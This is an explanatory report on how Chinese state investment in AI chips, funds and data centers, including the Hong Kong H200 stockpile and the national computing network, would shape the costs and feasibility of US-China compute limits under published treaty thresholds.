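# China's state investment in AI computing power and its effect on agreed limits

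## What a limit on computing power would restrict, and who decides in China

In China, the central government, state-owned companies and local governments all invest in the chips and data centers that artificial intelligence (AI) runs on. If the United States and China agreed to limit computing power, some of that investment could stop earning a return, and some planned projects might never start. A government that has paid for data centers might be less willing to limit them, because officials seldom accept losses they can avoid. But a state that owns the machines can switch them off without persuading or compensating a private owner, so ownership could make a limit easier to carry out. Neither effect has been tested. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI in 2026 and their governments have opened a dialogue on it, but they have announced no limit on computing power.

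The size of the loss depends heavily on the kind of limit. A cap on the computation that goes into a single AI model would let most data centers keep operating, while a cap on the total number of chips could leave some of them idle.

### Computing power, training and inference

Compute usually means the processing power that trains and runs AI models, and the chips and data centers that supply it. An AI data center is a building full of specialized chips and everything they need to work as one machine. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) counts networking equipment, power supplies and cooling as AI hardware, as well as chips. The owner also needs land and a connection to the power grid. The building can last for decades, but chips fall behind within several years, so an owner who wants to keep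 up has to keep buying new ones.

Engineers measure computation in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic such as an addition or a multiplication. They give the size of a computing job in FLOP and the speed of a machine in FLOP per second. A machine's speed is commonly compared with that of the H100, a chip from the American company Nvidia that performs about 10¹⁵ operations per second in the 16-bit number format common in AI. Chinese officials report capacity in EFLOPS, units of 10¹⁸ operations per second, so one EFLOPS is roughly the capacity of a thousand H100s.

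A developer trains a model by feeding it enormous amounts of text, images or other data and gradually adjusting its parameters, the billions of internal numbers that determine its behavior. A large training run uses thousands of connected chips for weeks or months. Running the finished model, which engineers call inference, takes far less computation per request, but a popular service handles millions of requests around the clock. Many chips can do both jobs, so an owner barred from training large models can still rent the chips out for inference. An inspector needs access to the machines to tell which job they are doing.

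Advisers writing for the United Nations (2025) favor controlling AI through compute because frontier AI requires it and because large hardware clusters are easier to monitor than data or algorithms. They note that the computation used to train frontier models had roughly doubled every six months for a decade.

### Kinds of limit

A training threshold caps the computation that may go into one model. It restricts how owners may use large connected clusters, without requiring them to remove chips or close data centers. A threshold need not be a ban. The Institute for Law & AI's *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* recommends treating it as a filter that triggers closer scrutiny. The closest precedent in arms control is the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, in which the United States and the Soviet Union capped underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons.

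A freeze holds each country at the capacity it has on a given date, as SALT I did in 1972 for the number of strategic missile launchers. Existing data centers keep running, but the freeze affects half-finished buildings and chips that companies have ordered but not installed. It also complicates replacing chips. If negotiators count operations per second, an owner who swaps old chips for faster ones must remove more chips than they install.

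An equal ceiling sets the same absolute limit for every country. A country above the ceiling has to switch off or dismantle chips it already owns, while a country below can keep building until it reaches the limit. The 1991 START treaty set an equal ceiling of 6,000 deployed warheads for each side, and according to Scher and colleagues, each had to phase out more than 4,000.

Governments could also limit chip production. This would restrict the factories that make processors, those that make the high-bandwidth memory placed beside them, and those that package and test the finished product. It would affect data centers later, when their owners could not expand or replace worn-out chips.

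The mildest measure is to require owners to register and report large clusters. This would apply to nearly every AI data center in a country without reducing their capacity. Owners would have to disclose where their chips are and, if foreign inspectors came to check, reveal some information about how they use them.

### The numbers in published proposals

*How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of eight proposals for international AI agreements, found numerical thresholds in only four. The thresholds from three of those are below. The first set comes from a draft treaty by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American nonprofit that wants to halt the development of AI far smarter than people. The survey lists the second set under the name of Andrea Miotti, lead author of "A Narrow Path", a plan from the campaign group ControlAI for a 20-year moratorium on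 the most powerful models. The third set comes from Anthony Aguirre, who has argued for preventing the development of superintelligence altogether. The conversions into H100s use the chip's 16-bit rate.

| Proposal | Training prohibited above | Training monitored or licensed above | Cluster prohibited above | Cluster monitored or licensed above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²² FLOP | no limit | 16 H100s |
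| Miotti, in *How to Catch a GPU* | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10¹⁹ FLOP per second (about 10,000 H100s) | 10¹⁷ FLOP per second (about 100 H100s) |
| Aguirre, in *How to Catch a GPU* | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁰ FLOP per second (about 100,000 H100s) | 10¹⁸ FLOP per second (about 1,000 H100s) |

The thresholds for the training bans differ by a factor of a thousand. DeepSeek-V3, the Chinese model that drew worldwide attention around the start of 2025, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. The draft by Scher and colleagues would have banned that training run, while under Miotti's thresholds it would not even have required a license.

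The stricter draft and the looser proposals differ just as widely in how they would affect data center owners. A data center with one EFLOPS of capacity, running at half its peak speed, would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about 23 days but would need more than sixty years to reach 10²⁷. Under the stricter draft, any Chinese city that owned a data center of that size would therefore have the capacity to commit a serious violation, and inspectors would have to monitor the site. Under the looser proposals, only very large clusters could break the training ban, and the separate cap on cluster size would prevent most of those.

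Scher and colleagues deliberately set their threshold low because better algorithms have cut the computation needed for a given level of ability by about a factor of three each year. A fixed threshold therefore permits more capable models over time. They would ban some AI research to slow this down, and they would let the treaty's technical body propose new thresholds, which China or the United States could veto. If a government signed a mild limit, its partners could ask for a tighter one a few years later.

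The draft by Scher and colleagues combines several kinds of limit. Within 120 days, each country would register every cluster larger than 16 H100s (about $500,000 worth of chips in 2025) and put it in a declared facility, then update the register at least every 90 days. Private owners could keep their chips and continue running existing models. Some small clusters would probably have to move into bigger data centers, where their owners would use them remotely. Training runs between the two thresholds would need written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors on site. The United States and China could jointly cap yearly chip production at a level that allows replacement and "modest expansion", but the draft does not freeze total capacity. Scher and colleagues concede that no political will for any of this exists yet.

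The AI companies' calls in 2026 were much vaguer. In June, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, said that a credible slowdown would need well-resourced labs in several countries to stop under the same conditions, each able to check on the others, Quartz (2026) reported. Within days, OpenAI asked for an international organization that could coordinate "slowing frontier development when needed", according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Joins Anthropic in Call for International AI Watchdog*. In July, more than 1,200 employees of leading labs, including Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, signed a letter titled "Pacing the Frontier". The letter asked the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown in case one became necessary, but did not ask anyone to slow down immediately, Fortune (2026) reported. Anthropic later went a little further. In a statement that Fortune (2026) quoted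 in September, it backed a verifiable mechanism for coordinated pacing "as soon as possible".

None of this gives negotiators a number they could use. Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) points out that the letter leaves the mechanisms undefined. The closest figures are in Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026), which proposes domestic safety duties, but no caps, for developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ FLOP and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research.

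In August 2026, AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* proposed requiring each AI company to use at least 70% of its compute to serve outside customers and 25% for safety research that it publishes. That would leave at most 5% for making models more capable. During a temporary pause, the customers' share would rise to 100%. The proposal is for American companies, though AI Futures Project thinks the same options would suit an international deal. All chips could stay in use under such a rule, so a state-owned company that rents them out would lose little unless its main customers were developers training new models.

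### Who decides in China

The Politburo, a group of the Chinese Communist Party's most senior leaders, would decide whether to accept a limit. In practice the choice would rest with its Standing Committee and above all with Xi Jinping. China's legislature ratifies important treaties, but it does not overrule the Party leadership.

Carrying out a limit would involve many more agencies. The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the economic planning agency, drafts the five-year plans. It and its local branches also screen large investment projects and review their energy use, which gives them a say over almost any big data center. The National Data Administration, a newer body under the NDRC, coordinates data infrastructure, including the state plan to link the country's data centers into one network. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) licenses data-center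 and telecom operators, guides the chip industry and publishes figures on computing capacity. If a treaty required a register of clusters, MIIT would be an obvious candidate to compile it.

Two other central bodies handle state finances. The Ministry of Finance runs the central budget, issues government bonds, allots borrowing quotas to the provinces, and has invested in the national chip fund. The State-owned Assets Supervision and Administration Commission (SASAC) oversees roughly a hundred large companies for the central government, including China Mobile, China Telecom and China Unicom. It sets their performance targets and grades their executives on the results, so an executive whose data centers lost revenue under a treaty would have to explain the shortfall to SASAC.

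Provincial and city governments control land, many permits, local subsidies and their own investment companies, and they compete with one another. In DigiChina's *Technology in China's 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China describes local governments racing to build data centers to meet digitalization targets, often with little regard for the local grid or actual demand.

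The five-year plan is meant to coordinate all these bodies. The Party's Central Committee issues recommendations, the NDRC turns them into a full text, and the legislature approves it. Ministries and provinces then write their own plans to match, and superiors judge officials partly by whether they meet the targets. The plan is not a budget, and it leaves many details open. In the same DigiChina forum, Paul Triolo of the Asia Society Policy Institute calls the plans "high-level guidance", and Ben Murphy of Georgetown University finds the latest one short on specifics.

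The latest five-year plan, the fifteenth, runs from 2026 to 2030. It calls for national hubs of computing clusters, proposes exploring "ultra-large" clusters for AI, and encourages government purchases of computing services. It also aims to restrain the local race to build computing capacity by having central planners again decide where capacity goes. American export controls have made advanced chips scarce in China, and Schaefer reads the plan as an attempt to get more out of the hardware already there.

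China's planners want state-owned enterprises and government agencies to shift their computing to large cloud providers, which would also suit a treaty. Schaefer cites an estimate that about 28% of Chinese organizations' computing runs on cloud services, against roughly 60% in the United States, and attributes the low share to state-owned enterprises and agencies that keep servers on their own premises. Where these on-site servers hold more than a handful of AI chips, the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would require their owners to declare the chips and perhaps move them. The planners, however, want total capacity to grow.

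### What counts as a public stake

A public stake is what public bodies would lose under a limit, which is different from what they have spent. Money already spent on a data center is gone with or without a treaty, and an expensive site with few customers has little future income to lose. The stake also includes planned projects, such as a cluster that a freeze would cancel. Economists call an existing site that can no longer earn its expected return a stranded asset, and the canceled cluster is forgone investment. An equal ceiling set below a country's present capacity produces stranded assets, while a freeze mostly produces forgone investment, which is easier to bear politically because no site has to close.

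Equity is the most exposed kind of stake because a fund or state-owned enterprise that holds shares in a chip factory or data-center company absorbs losses before any lender does. A limit on chip production would hurt these shareholders most, and a training threshold would hurt them much less.

Lending is safer, since a lender loses only if the borrower cannot pay. But the sums can be large, and the state owns China's biggest banks. Triolo notes in the DigiChina forum that some major banks were aiming to increase loans to innovative companies by around 30% in 2026. Only part of that lending is related to data centers. If a city's investment company has borrowed to build a data center and the tenants leave, the city may have to repay the debt itself.

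Operating revenue is the income from renting out chips and selling cloud services. Most of the state-owned telecom companies' stake is in this revenue and the equity behind it. How much they would lose depends on their customers. A ban on large training runs would drive away developers but leave ordinary users of AI services, whose demand might or might not be enough to use the capacity the developers had rented.

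Local governments also care about tax and growth. Building a data center temporarily adds to a city's investment figures, and the finished site pays some tax but employs few people. Jeremy Wallace of Johns Hopkins University writes in the DigiChina forum that the new plan does so little to displace coal because it is politically hard to lay off miners and cut off companies that pay tax. Data centers have no comparable workforce, so resistance to a limit on computing power should be weaker, at least for now.

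Political commitment can't be measured in money. It consists of what leaders have publicly promised and what officials have staked their careers on. The fifteenth plan mentions AI 52 times, up from six in its predecessor, according to a count by Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute for International Economics in the same forum. Leaders who have tied the country's economic future to AI would find a hard cap embarrassing to explain, even if little money were at risk. A mayor who championed a data center that now stands half empty may resist closing it to avoid admitting a mistake, or may be glad to have a treaty to blame.

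## State investment funds and the push for Chinese chips

Government guidance funds hold much of the state-owned equity in Chinese AI companies and chipmakers. They invest public money in industries the state favors and try to attract other investors. A broad range of state bodies often owns a fund jointly, and Li and Ban (2025) argue in *Financing Technological Innovation in China* that this is part of what distinguishes the funds from public venture capital in Europe or South Korea. If a limit on compute reduced the value of such a fund, several public bodies would share the loss.

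### From the treasury to the company

The national venture capital guidance fund, which the finance ministry and the NDRC launched in 2025, passes finance ministry money to companies through three tiers, according to Wang in *Why China’s AI Bubble Is Also Industrial Policy*, an article that draws on interviews with Chinese investors. A national company invests in three regional funds, which cover Beijing and its surroundings, the Yangtze River Delta, and the Greater Bay Area in the south. The regional funds invest in smaller sub-funds, which private venture capital firms typically run, and the sub-fund managers buy shares in companies.

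The national fund has 100 billion yuan ($14 billion), and its planners hope to attract about ten times as much, a trillion yuan, in regional and private capital over its lifetime. Some of that capital would also be public, because provinces and cities invest too.

Guidance funds nominally last 15 to 20 years, long enough for a chip company to develop a product and start making money. But each investor in the chain attaches conditions, and most want results much sooner.

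Local governments often impose a reinvestment quota, which requires a company that takes their money to bring some capital back to the local economy, for example by opening a factory there. Local officials also change posts every three to five years and want measurable progress before their next review, so they have little use for a research project that will take eight years.

Private managers are also in a hurry. Chinese venture funds have shorter lives than Western ones, and companies now find it harder to list on a stock exchange, which is how early investors usually cash out. Wang reports that more than 80% of Chinese venture and private-equity deals include a redemption clause. If the company misses a listing deadline, a revenue target or a target valuation, it must buy back the investor's shares with interest. About two-thirds of the time, the founder is personally liable too. Guidance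 from China's Supreme People's Court gives investors six months to use this right once it arises, so each has a reason to demand repayment before the others do. By the time the money reaches a company, the 20-year horizon has often shrunk to three to five years.

A compute limit could trigger these clauses. If a freeze cut a chip designer's orders and the designer missed its revenue target, its investors could all demand their money back at once. That would shift the loss from the funds to the company and its founder, but only as far as they could pay. A fund that enforced its clause against a bankrupt company would still lose most of its investment.

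### Guangzhou's AI fund

The southern city of Guangzhou launched a 20-billion-yuan ($2.9 billion) AI fund in April 2026, as Song (2026) reported in *Guangzhou Forms USD2.9 billion Fund*. The city government will supply at most 35% of the money, and the city and its districts together at most 40%, or 8 billion yuan. At least 12 billion yuan must come from elsewhere. Officials say they want to attract private capital, but the published limits apply only to the governments' own contributions, so a state-owned company or bank could perhaps supply some of the rest.

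The fund will start with three sub-funds of 500 million to 3 billion yuan each, so the first phase will come to at most 9 billion yuan, less than half the advertised total.

Guangzhou has also set a minimum return of 4% a year. If that compounds, the city's maximum contribution of 7 billion yuan would have to grow to about 10.4 billion over ten years. Most venture investors would consider 4% modest, but it is well above what a city expects back from a subsidy. The minimum gives managers a reason to favor companies that already have customers over risky research. It would also make the financial cost of a compute limit easy to see, because the city plans to track the fund's performance throughout its life and officials would have to account for any shortfall.

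Guangzhou was investing in AI long before this. At the end of 2025, city-owned companies managed more than 500 funds. AI was one of the main investment areas for nearly 200 of these, which had over 160 billion yuan between them, though they also invest in other areas. They have backed companies including the AI chip designer Cambricon and the chip manufacturer CanSemi.

Beijing has been trying to bring the local funds under control. The State Council General Office's *Guiding Opinions* (2025) set out ways to stop local governments from using funds to poach companies from their neighbors and officials from micromanaging investments. They also lengthen the periods over which superiors evaluate funds, allow more losses and bar local governments from creating funds solely to attract businesses, according to KrASIA's *How will China's government investment funds evolve under new guidelines?* In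 January 2026 the NDRC and three ministries issued the first national framework on where government funds should invest and who should manage them. The framework is meant to prevent waste and keep regions from all investing in the same things, Zhu (2026) reported in *China Issues First National Framework for Gov't Investment Funds*.

Central planners therefore already consider some of this investment wasteful and might not much mind if a compute limit prevented it, though the city governments that planned the projects probably would.

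### The size of the funds

By the end of 2024, investors had committed 7.7 trillion yuan ($1.1 trillion) to 2,178 guidance funds, according to a figure Wang takes from the Chinese research firm Zero2IPO. This total is the funds' registered capital, which investors have promised but not necessarily paid in. It also includes partnerships that build ordinary infrastructure. Without them, 2,023 funds had commitments of 6.44 trillion yuan, or 62% of their 10.39 trillion yuan target.

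Nearly a quarter of guidance-fund capital went to AI-related companies between 2000 and 2023, according to Wang. Much of the 7.7 trillion yuan may never have been invested, so a quarter of that figure is not a reliable estimate of China's public investment in AI.

The largest chip fund is the National Integrated Circuit Industry Investment Fund, better known as the Big Fund. It dates from 2014, and its main backers were the Ministry of Finance and the state-owned China Development Bank, which lends for government priorities. Its three rounds total about 687 billion yuan. It has invested in SMIC, China's leading contract chip manufacturer, in the memory maker YMTC, and in companies that supply chip factories with equipment and materials.

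The third round also helped pay for a separate AI fund of 60 billion yuan ($8.2 billion), created in January 2025. Cao's *New AI fund in China to pour US$8 billion into early-stage projects* describes it as a joint venture between the Big Fund and Guozhi Investment, a state-backed firm in Shanghai. Adding the 60 billion to the Big Fund's 344 billion therefore counts some money twice. Adding the regional funds to the national venture fund does the same, since part of their capital comes from its 100 billion yuan.

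| Fund | Size in yuan | What the figure counts | Main investments |
|---|---|---|---|
| All guidance funds, end of 2024 | 7.7 trillion | Commitments, including infrastructure partnerships | Many industries |
| Big Fund, first round (2014) | 138.7 billion | One round | Chip factories, equipment and materials |
| Big Fund, second round (2019) | 204 billion | One round | The same |
| Big Fund, third round (2024) | 344 billion | Registered capital, some of which went into the national AI fund | The same, with more emphasis on AI chips |
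| National AI fund (January 2025) | 60 billion | Whole fund, including Big Fund money | Early-stage AI companies |
| National venture guidance fund (2025) | 100 billion | The national tier only | Start-ups in AI, chips, quantum technology, biotech and other fields |
| Guangzhou AI fund (2026) | 20 billion | Planned total, at most 40% from city and district governments | AI companies |

State-owned capital supplied 82% of the new money that outside investors put into Chinese venture funds in 2024, according to Wang. Yue (2025), in the financial magazine Caixin Weekly, similarly reports that government investment funds account for more than 80% of the funding in China's primary market, where companies sell new shares to investors.

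The 82% figure is so high partly because other investors had left. Deals involving foreign investors fell from 54.8% of Chinese venture deals by value in 2018 to about 20% in 2023, and total fundraising in 2024 was the lowest in almost a decade. The 82% is therefore a large share of a smaller market. It also excludes what big technology companies such as Alibaba and ByteDance spend on their own data centers, so it does not mean that the state pays for 82% of Chinese AI.

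Chambers' *Investment Funds 2026* (2026) reports that fundraising recovered in 2025 and that state-backed investors remained a main force in private equity. Official policy is to reduce the state's dominance. Xinhua's *China to promote high-quality development of government investment funds* (2025) reports that, under the 2025 guidelines, funds should avoid crowding out private capital.

### How a cap would affect chipmakers and start-ups

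Most of the Big Fund's money has gone into companies that make chips or supply chip factories. These companies have the most to lose from a limit on chip production. A factory costs billions of dollars before it sells anything, and its owners need high output to recover the money. A limit would also defeat the fund's purpose, which is to expand Chinese production.

A freeze on total capacity would reduce total chip sales, because data center owners would buy chips only to replace old ones. Chinese chipmakers could offset at least some of this loss by taking sales from foreign companies. They supplied just over 41% of the AI chips shipped in China in 2025, according to Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026). If a freeze halved total shipments, they could sell as many chips as before by raising their share to about 82%. A training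 threshold would reduce their sales less than a freeze would, since customers would go on buying chips for inference.

The venture funds and the national AI fund have more varied investments. The AI fund can invest in computing power, algorithms, data and applications, and an official who oversees it singled out robotics as a priority. A training threshold would hurt start-ups that build large models. It would do little direct harm to a company that makes robots or adapts existing models for hospitals, though it would make such a company wait longer for better models. A freeze could affect all these companies by making rented compute more expensive.

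Venture investors also expect many of their companies to fail. Wang cites a count of roughly 80,000 Chinese AI companies that closed or deregistered within two years. If a limit put more AI companies out of business, the state could absorb the loss. The failure of SMIC would be harder to absorb, because China has few alternatives to it and the government has spent more than a decade building it up.

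Guidance funds appear to play a smaller part in data centers, where state-owned telecom companies and local subsidies are more important. But data centers buy chips, and the central government has made sure that many of them buy Chinese ones.

### Rules that create customers

Reuters reported that in 2025 Beijing issued guidance requiring new data center projects with any state funding to use only Chinese AI chips. The rule covers many projects because so many public bodies invest in or subsidize data centers. If a city pays even a small part of the cost, the whole site may have to use Chinese chips.

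Planners may extend the policy. In June 2026 Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the NDRC and other agencies were drafting a plan to spend about 2 trillion yuan on data centers over five years. Under the plan, Chinese suppliers such as Huawei would provide at least 80% of the technology, including AI chips. The plan was at an early stage and could change.

These rules give Chinese chipmakers a market they might not win on price or performance. They also link two public investments, because the state owns shares in the chipmaker and helps pay for the data center that must buy its chips. If a compute limit stopped the data center from expanding, the chipmaker would lose a sale too. Public bodies could then lose on both investments, which would not happen if the data center had planned to buy its chips from Nvidia.

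American export controls have also helped Chinese chipmakers by keeping the best products of Nvidia, their strongest competitor, out of China. The United States began restricting sales of advanced chips to China in October 2022 and has tightened the rules several times since. The controls have strengthened the case for public investment too. Beijing set up its 60-billion-yuan AI fund days after Washington tightened the rules in January 2025, though planning for a fund of that size must have begun earlier.

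### The Nvidia chips in Hong Kong

Beijing's commitment to Chinese chips faced a harder test in 2025, when the Trump administration relaxed a restriction and agreed to let Nvidia sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers. Chinese chipmakers have yet to match the H200, an older Nvidia chip that is especially useful for training. By May 2026 the US Commerce Department had approved about ten buyers to purchase up to 75,000 chips each, but Nvidia had not delivered any.

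Trump said China had not approved the purchases because "they want to develop their own." According to Fudan University's analysis, this leaves out Washington's terms. The US government wanted a share of the sales revenue and required the chips to pass through the United States for testing, which raised fears in China of tampering and hidden backdoors. Both explanations are plausible, and both could be true. But Trump's fits later events better, because Beijing then based its approvals on what its own industry could not yet supply.

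In July, Chinese officials told companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they could buy a limited number of Nvidia H200s if they explained how many they needed and why. The total might stay below 200,000, according to The Straits Times' *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (2026). The chips were for training, and officials wanted the companies to prefer Chinese processors for inference. Analysts quoted in Feng's *Game-changer?* (2026) saw the purchases as a temporary way to ease a shortage of training capacity and thought self-sufficiency was still the goal.

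By August, ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 H200s, although Washington had cleared each to buy up to 100,000. To support domestic chipmakers, Beijing wanted them to keep the rest outside the mainland, according to a Financial Times report summarized in Reuters' *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026). Regulators told the companies they could ship the chips to Hong Kong, which has its own customs border.

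About 600,000 H200s had piled up in Hong Kong by early November, according to unnamed sources cited in AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). An H200 performs 16-bit arithmetic about as fast as an H100, so the stockpile has a combined peak speed of roughly 600 EFLOPS. If all the chips were connected and run at half that speed, they could complete a training run of 10²⁷ FLOP in about 39 days. The looser treaty proposals by Miotti and Aguirre would ban training at that size.

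Prices on the unofficial market suggest that Chinese companies badly wanted the chips. By the end of October, sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan for a server with eight H200s, about three times the price a year earlier. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had also ordered more than 3 million of a weaker Nvidia product that US rules allow, at a total list price of over $35 billion. Chips were scarce even though many Chinese data centers stand largely idle, because most of those sites don't have chips good enough to train a large model.

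### Renting chips abroad

Chinese companies could also rent Nvidia chips in foreign data centers. This made Beijing's import policy less damaging, since a developer that could not install H200s in Shanghai might use similar chips in Malaysia over the internet.

The United States moved to close this route on November 19, 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a license from anyone who exports or transfers advanced American chips knowing that they will go to a data center anywhere in the world that supplies a significant amount of compute to companies headquartered in China. Operators already serving such customers have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a license to continue. The rule exempts commercial recommendation systems, such as those online shops use to suggest products.

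It also requires licenses for most shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where American officials see a high risk that buyers will pass the chips on. And it makes it harder for chip designers in restricted countries to have advanced chips made abroad, which gives Beijing another reason to invest in factories at home.

Treaty negotiators might find the rule's definition of significant compute useful. The threshold is more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026). This measure is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it processes. An H100 scores about 16,000, so the threshold equals roughly 750 H100s, which is between the cluster sizes at which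 Miotti and Aguirre would each begin monitoring. The United States is thus already trying to regulate compute at the scale of these proposals, although it relies on companies to investigate their customers instead of sending inspectors.

The early effects are mainly on companies that train large models. The Chinese developer Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or longer if it loses all access to overseas compute, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Its competitor Z.AI had planned to release its next flagship model in November but may now have to wait until 2027, partly because American companies have become better at preventing distillation. In distillation, a developer trains a model on the answers of a more capable one.

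### What Beijing gave up

In 2026 Beijing chose to leave hundreds of thousands of advanced chips in Hong Kong rather than bring them into mainland data centers. If it had believed that the next few months of AI development would decide everything, it would probably have taken the chips and dealt with its dependence on Nvidia later. The choice suggests that Chinese leaders will accept slower progress when they have a good enough reason, which is encouraging for anyone who hopes to negotiate a limit.

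Their reason, however, was to protect an industry the state has paid for. The H200 decision hurt ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent most and mainly benefited Chinese chipmakers, including those that guidance funds partly own. A production limit or a strict freeze would hurt those same chipmakers. The decision is therefore poor evidence that Beijing would accept losses on its own investments. If anything, it shows that officials will overrule the country's largest technology companies to protect those investments.

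Beijing also expected Chinese companies to have less compute for only a few years, until a domestic industry that no foreign government could cut off supplied them with more. Beijing can reverse its decision whenever it likes, as it partly did in July. A treaty that froze China's capacity would make the shortage permanent, or at least prolong it until both countries agreed to lift the limit.

The new American rule makes Beijing's policy of keeping H200s out of the mainland more damaging to China's AI companies. While developers could rent chips abroad, the policy didn't have to hold back the best of them very much. If Moonshot and others lose that access, the stockpile in Hong Kong will be one of the quickest ways to replace it. If Beijing still refuses to let those chips in, its refusal would be much stronger evidence than the events of 2026 that it puts self-reliance ahead of keeping up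 with American models.

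## East Data West Computing and the national computing network

The central government also influences where China's AI chips go. In 2022 it launched East Data West Computing, a program to build data centers in inland regions with cheap electricity and use them for computing work from the coast. The program has since grown into a plan for one national computing network. Officials now collect data on most of the country's AI capacity, mainly to help data centers sell what they aren't using. A compute limit would require much of the same data.

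### Cheap power in the west, customers in the east

Most of China's internet companies, banks and manufacturers are near the east coast, where land and electricity are expensive. The west and north have plenty of wind, sun and coal but far fewer customers. In Inner Mongolia, renewable electricity costs around 0.35 yuan (5 US cents) per kilowatt-hour, and the air is cold enough to cool servers for nearly ten months a year, according to *China builds national computing network as key pillar of new infrastructure* (2026) from the state news agency Xinhua. In Zhongwei, on the edge of the Tengger Desert, a 500-megawatt solar plant supplies nearby data centers over four dedicated lines. A China Mobile manager estimates that the location saves 100 million yuan a year on electricity compared with the coast, according to *“十五五”开局之年推进算力网建设观察* (2026) on Xinhua's Chinese site, 新华网.

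*Navigating the AI-Energy Nexus with Geopolitical Insight* (Kalra, Wang and Arciniegas Rueda, 2025) describes how Beijing had already moved water from the south to the dry north and electricity from the west to the coast. Beijing made eastern provinces take western power whether or not the price was competitive. With computing, it has relied more on persuasion. A government action plan for linking data centers, *算力互联互通行动计划*, calls for the market to lead the work and the government to promote it.

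The 2022 program named eight hubs. Three are the regions around Beijing, Shanghai and Guangzhou, where demand is highest, and a fourth covers the inland cities of Chengdu and Chongqing. The other four are Inner Mongolia, Ningxia, Gansu and Guizhou, which mainly offer cheap power. Within the hubs, planners picked ten clusters as sites for large data centers. Even in the east, these tend to be outside the biggest cities. The Beijing region's cluster, for example, is in Zhangjiakou, about 160 kilometers northwest of Beijing.

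The program also set technical targets. Power usage effectiveness (PUE) was supposed to be no higher than 1.25 in eastern clusters and 1.2 in western ones. PUE is a data center's total electricity use divided by the electricity that reaches its computing equipment, so a PUE of 1.25 means that cooling and other overheads add 25%. At least 65% of server racks were supposed to be in use. A follow-up plan in 2023 aimed to keep network delay between hubs within 20 milliseconds and to put at least 60% of new capacity in the hubs.

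### Which work can move

A signal travels about 200 kilometers per millisecond through optical fiber, so using a data center 2,000 kilometers away adds roughly 20 milliseconds to a round trip. Someone who waits several seconds for a chatbot's answer won't notice the delay, but it might disrupt a stock-trading system or a factory robot, so that kind of work has to stay nearby.

Training a model, rendering a film or storing backups can be done almost anywhere, as long as the data can get there. Sending a petabyte (a million gigabytes) takes more than nine days at 10 gigabits per second but less than six hours at 400 gigabits per second, the speed MIIT wants on the main routes.

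Splitting one training run between distant sites is much harder, because the chips have to exchange results constantly. Faster links may make it easier. *锚定AI新型基础设施 算力网攻坚进行时* (2026), a China Securities Journal article on the portal NetEase (网易), reports that China Telecom and two partners recently sent 128 terabits per second through about 1,000 kilometers of hollow-core fiber, in which light travels faster than in glass. If developers could train models over such links, they could more easily evade a cap on the size of a single cluster by joining several permitted clusters together.

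Demand for AI computing is also shifting toward inference. Baidu's founder Robin Li says inference now matters as much as training, which used to dominate. Requests to AI services come from all over the country and rise and fall during the day, so regions have more to gain from sharing capacity. The Party newspaper People's Daily, 人民日报 (2026), describes a hospital in Hubei province where a doctor uploads a CT scan and gets an initial AI analysis in under ten seconds. The local network operator can send such work to a nearby site or to a national hub about 10 milliseconds from the provincial capital.

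### Results against the targets

CGTN (2026) reported that the eight hubs had more than 80% of China's AI capacity by the end of March 2026. This is well above the 60% target for new capacity, but it doesn't show how much work moved west, because the hubs include the areas around Beijing, Shanghai and Guangzhou. Inner Mongolia provides better evidence of that move. According to Xinhua, 20 of China's 30 leading private computing companies had set up there by mid-2026, with a combined investment of more than 200 billion yuan.

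The program has met its target for network delay. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute under MIIT, reported that delays on all connections between the hubs' clusters were within 20 milliseconds in mid-2026. This figure covers only the optical links, and routers and servers add further delay.

Progress on efficiency has been slower. MIIT's plan for the communications industry, *信息通信行业发展“十五五”规划* (2026), lists a PUE of 1.25 for new large data centers in 2025 and sets a target of less than 1.2 by 2030. This national target is the same as the one for western clusters in 2022.

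About 63% of the racks in the hubs were in use by mid-2024, just short of the 65% target. This is a weak measure of demand because it includes racks whose servers are idle. An official glossary on the Beijing city government's website, *名词解释*, defines utilization as the number of racks in use divided by the total number of racks.

### From choosing sites to building a network

The program put data centers in sensible places but did not make them work together. Regions mostly built their own, with different chips and technical standards, and one center could be full while another was idle. The 15th Five-Year Plan therefore calls for a single national network. In the DigiChina forum, Schaefer says the network is meant to pool computing power and send work to underused data centers.

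In April 2026 the Politburo made computing one of "six networks" that the country should build up, along with water, power grids, telecommunications, underground city pipes and logistics. In May, Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang, a member of the Politburo Standing Committee, toured computing sites in Beijing, Hebei and Inner Mongolia and called for stronger central planning of the national computing network, according to 中国日报网's *全国一体化算力网 national integrated computing power network* (2026), a China Daily glossary entry.

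Officials call the current layout "8+10+3". The eight hubs and ten clusters date from 2022. In the three new zones, planners coordinate data centers with the electricity supply.

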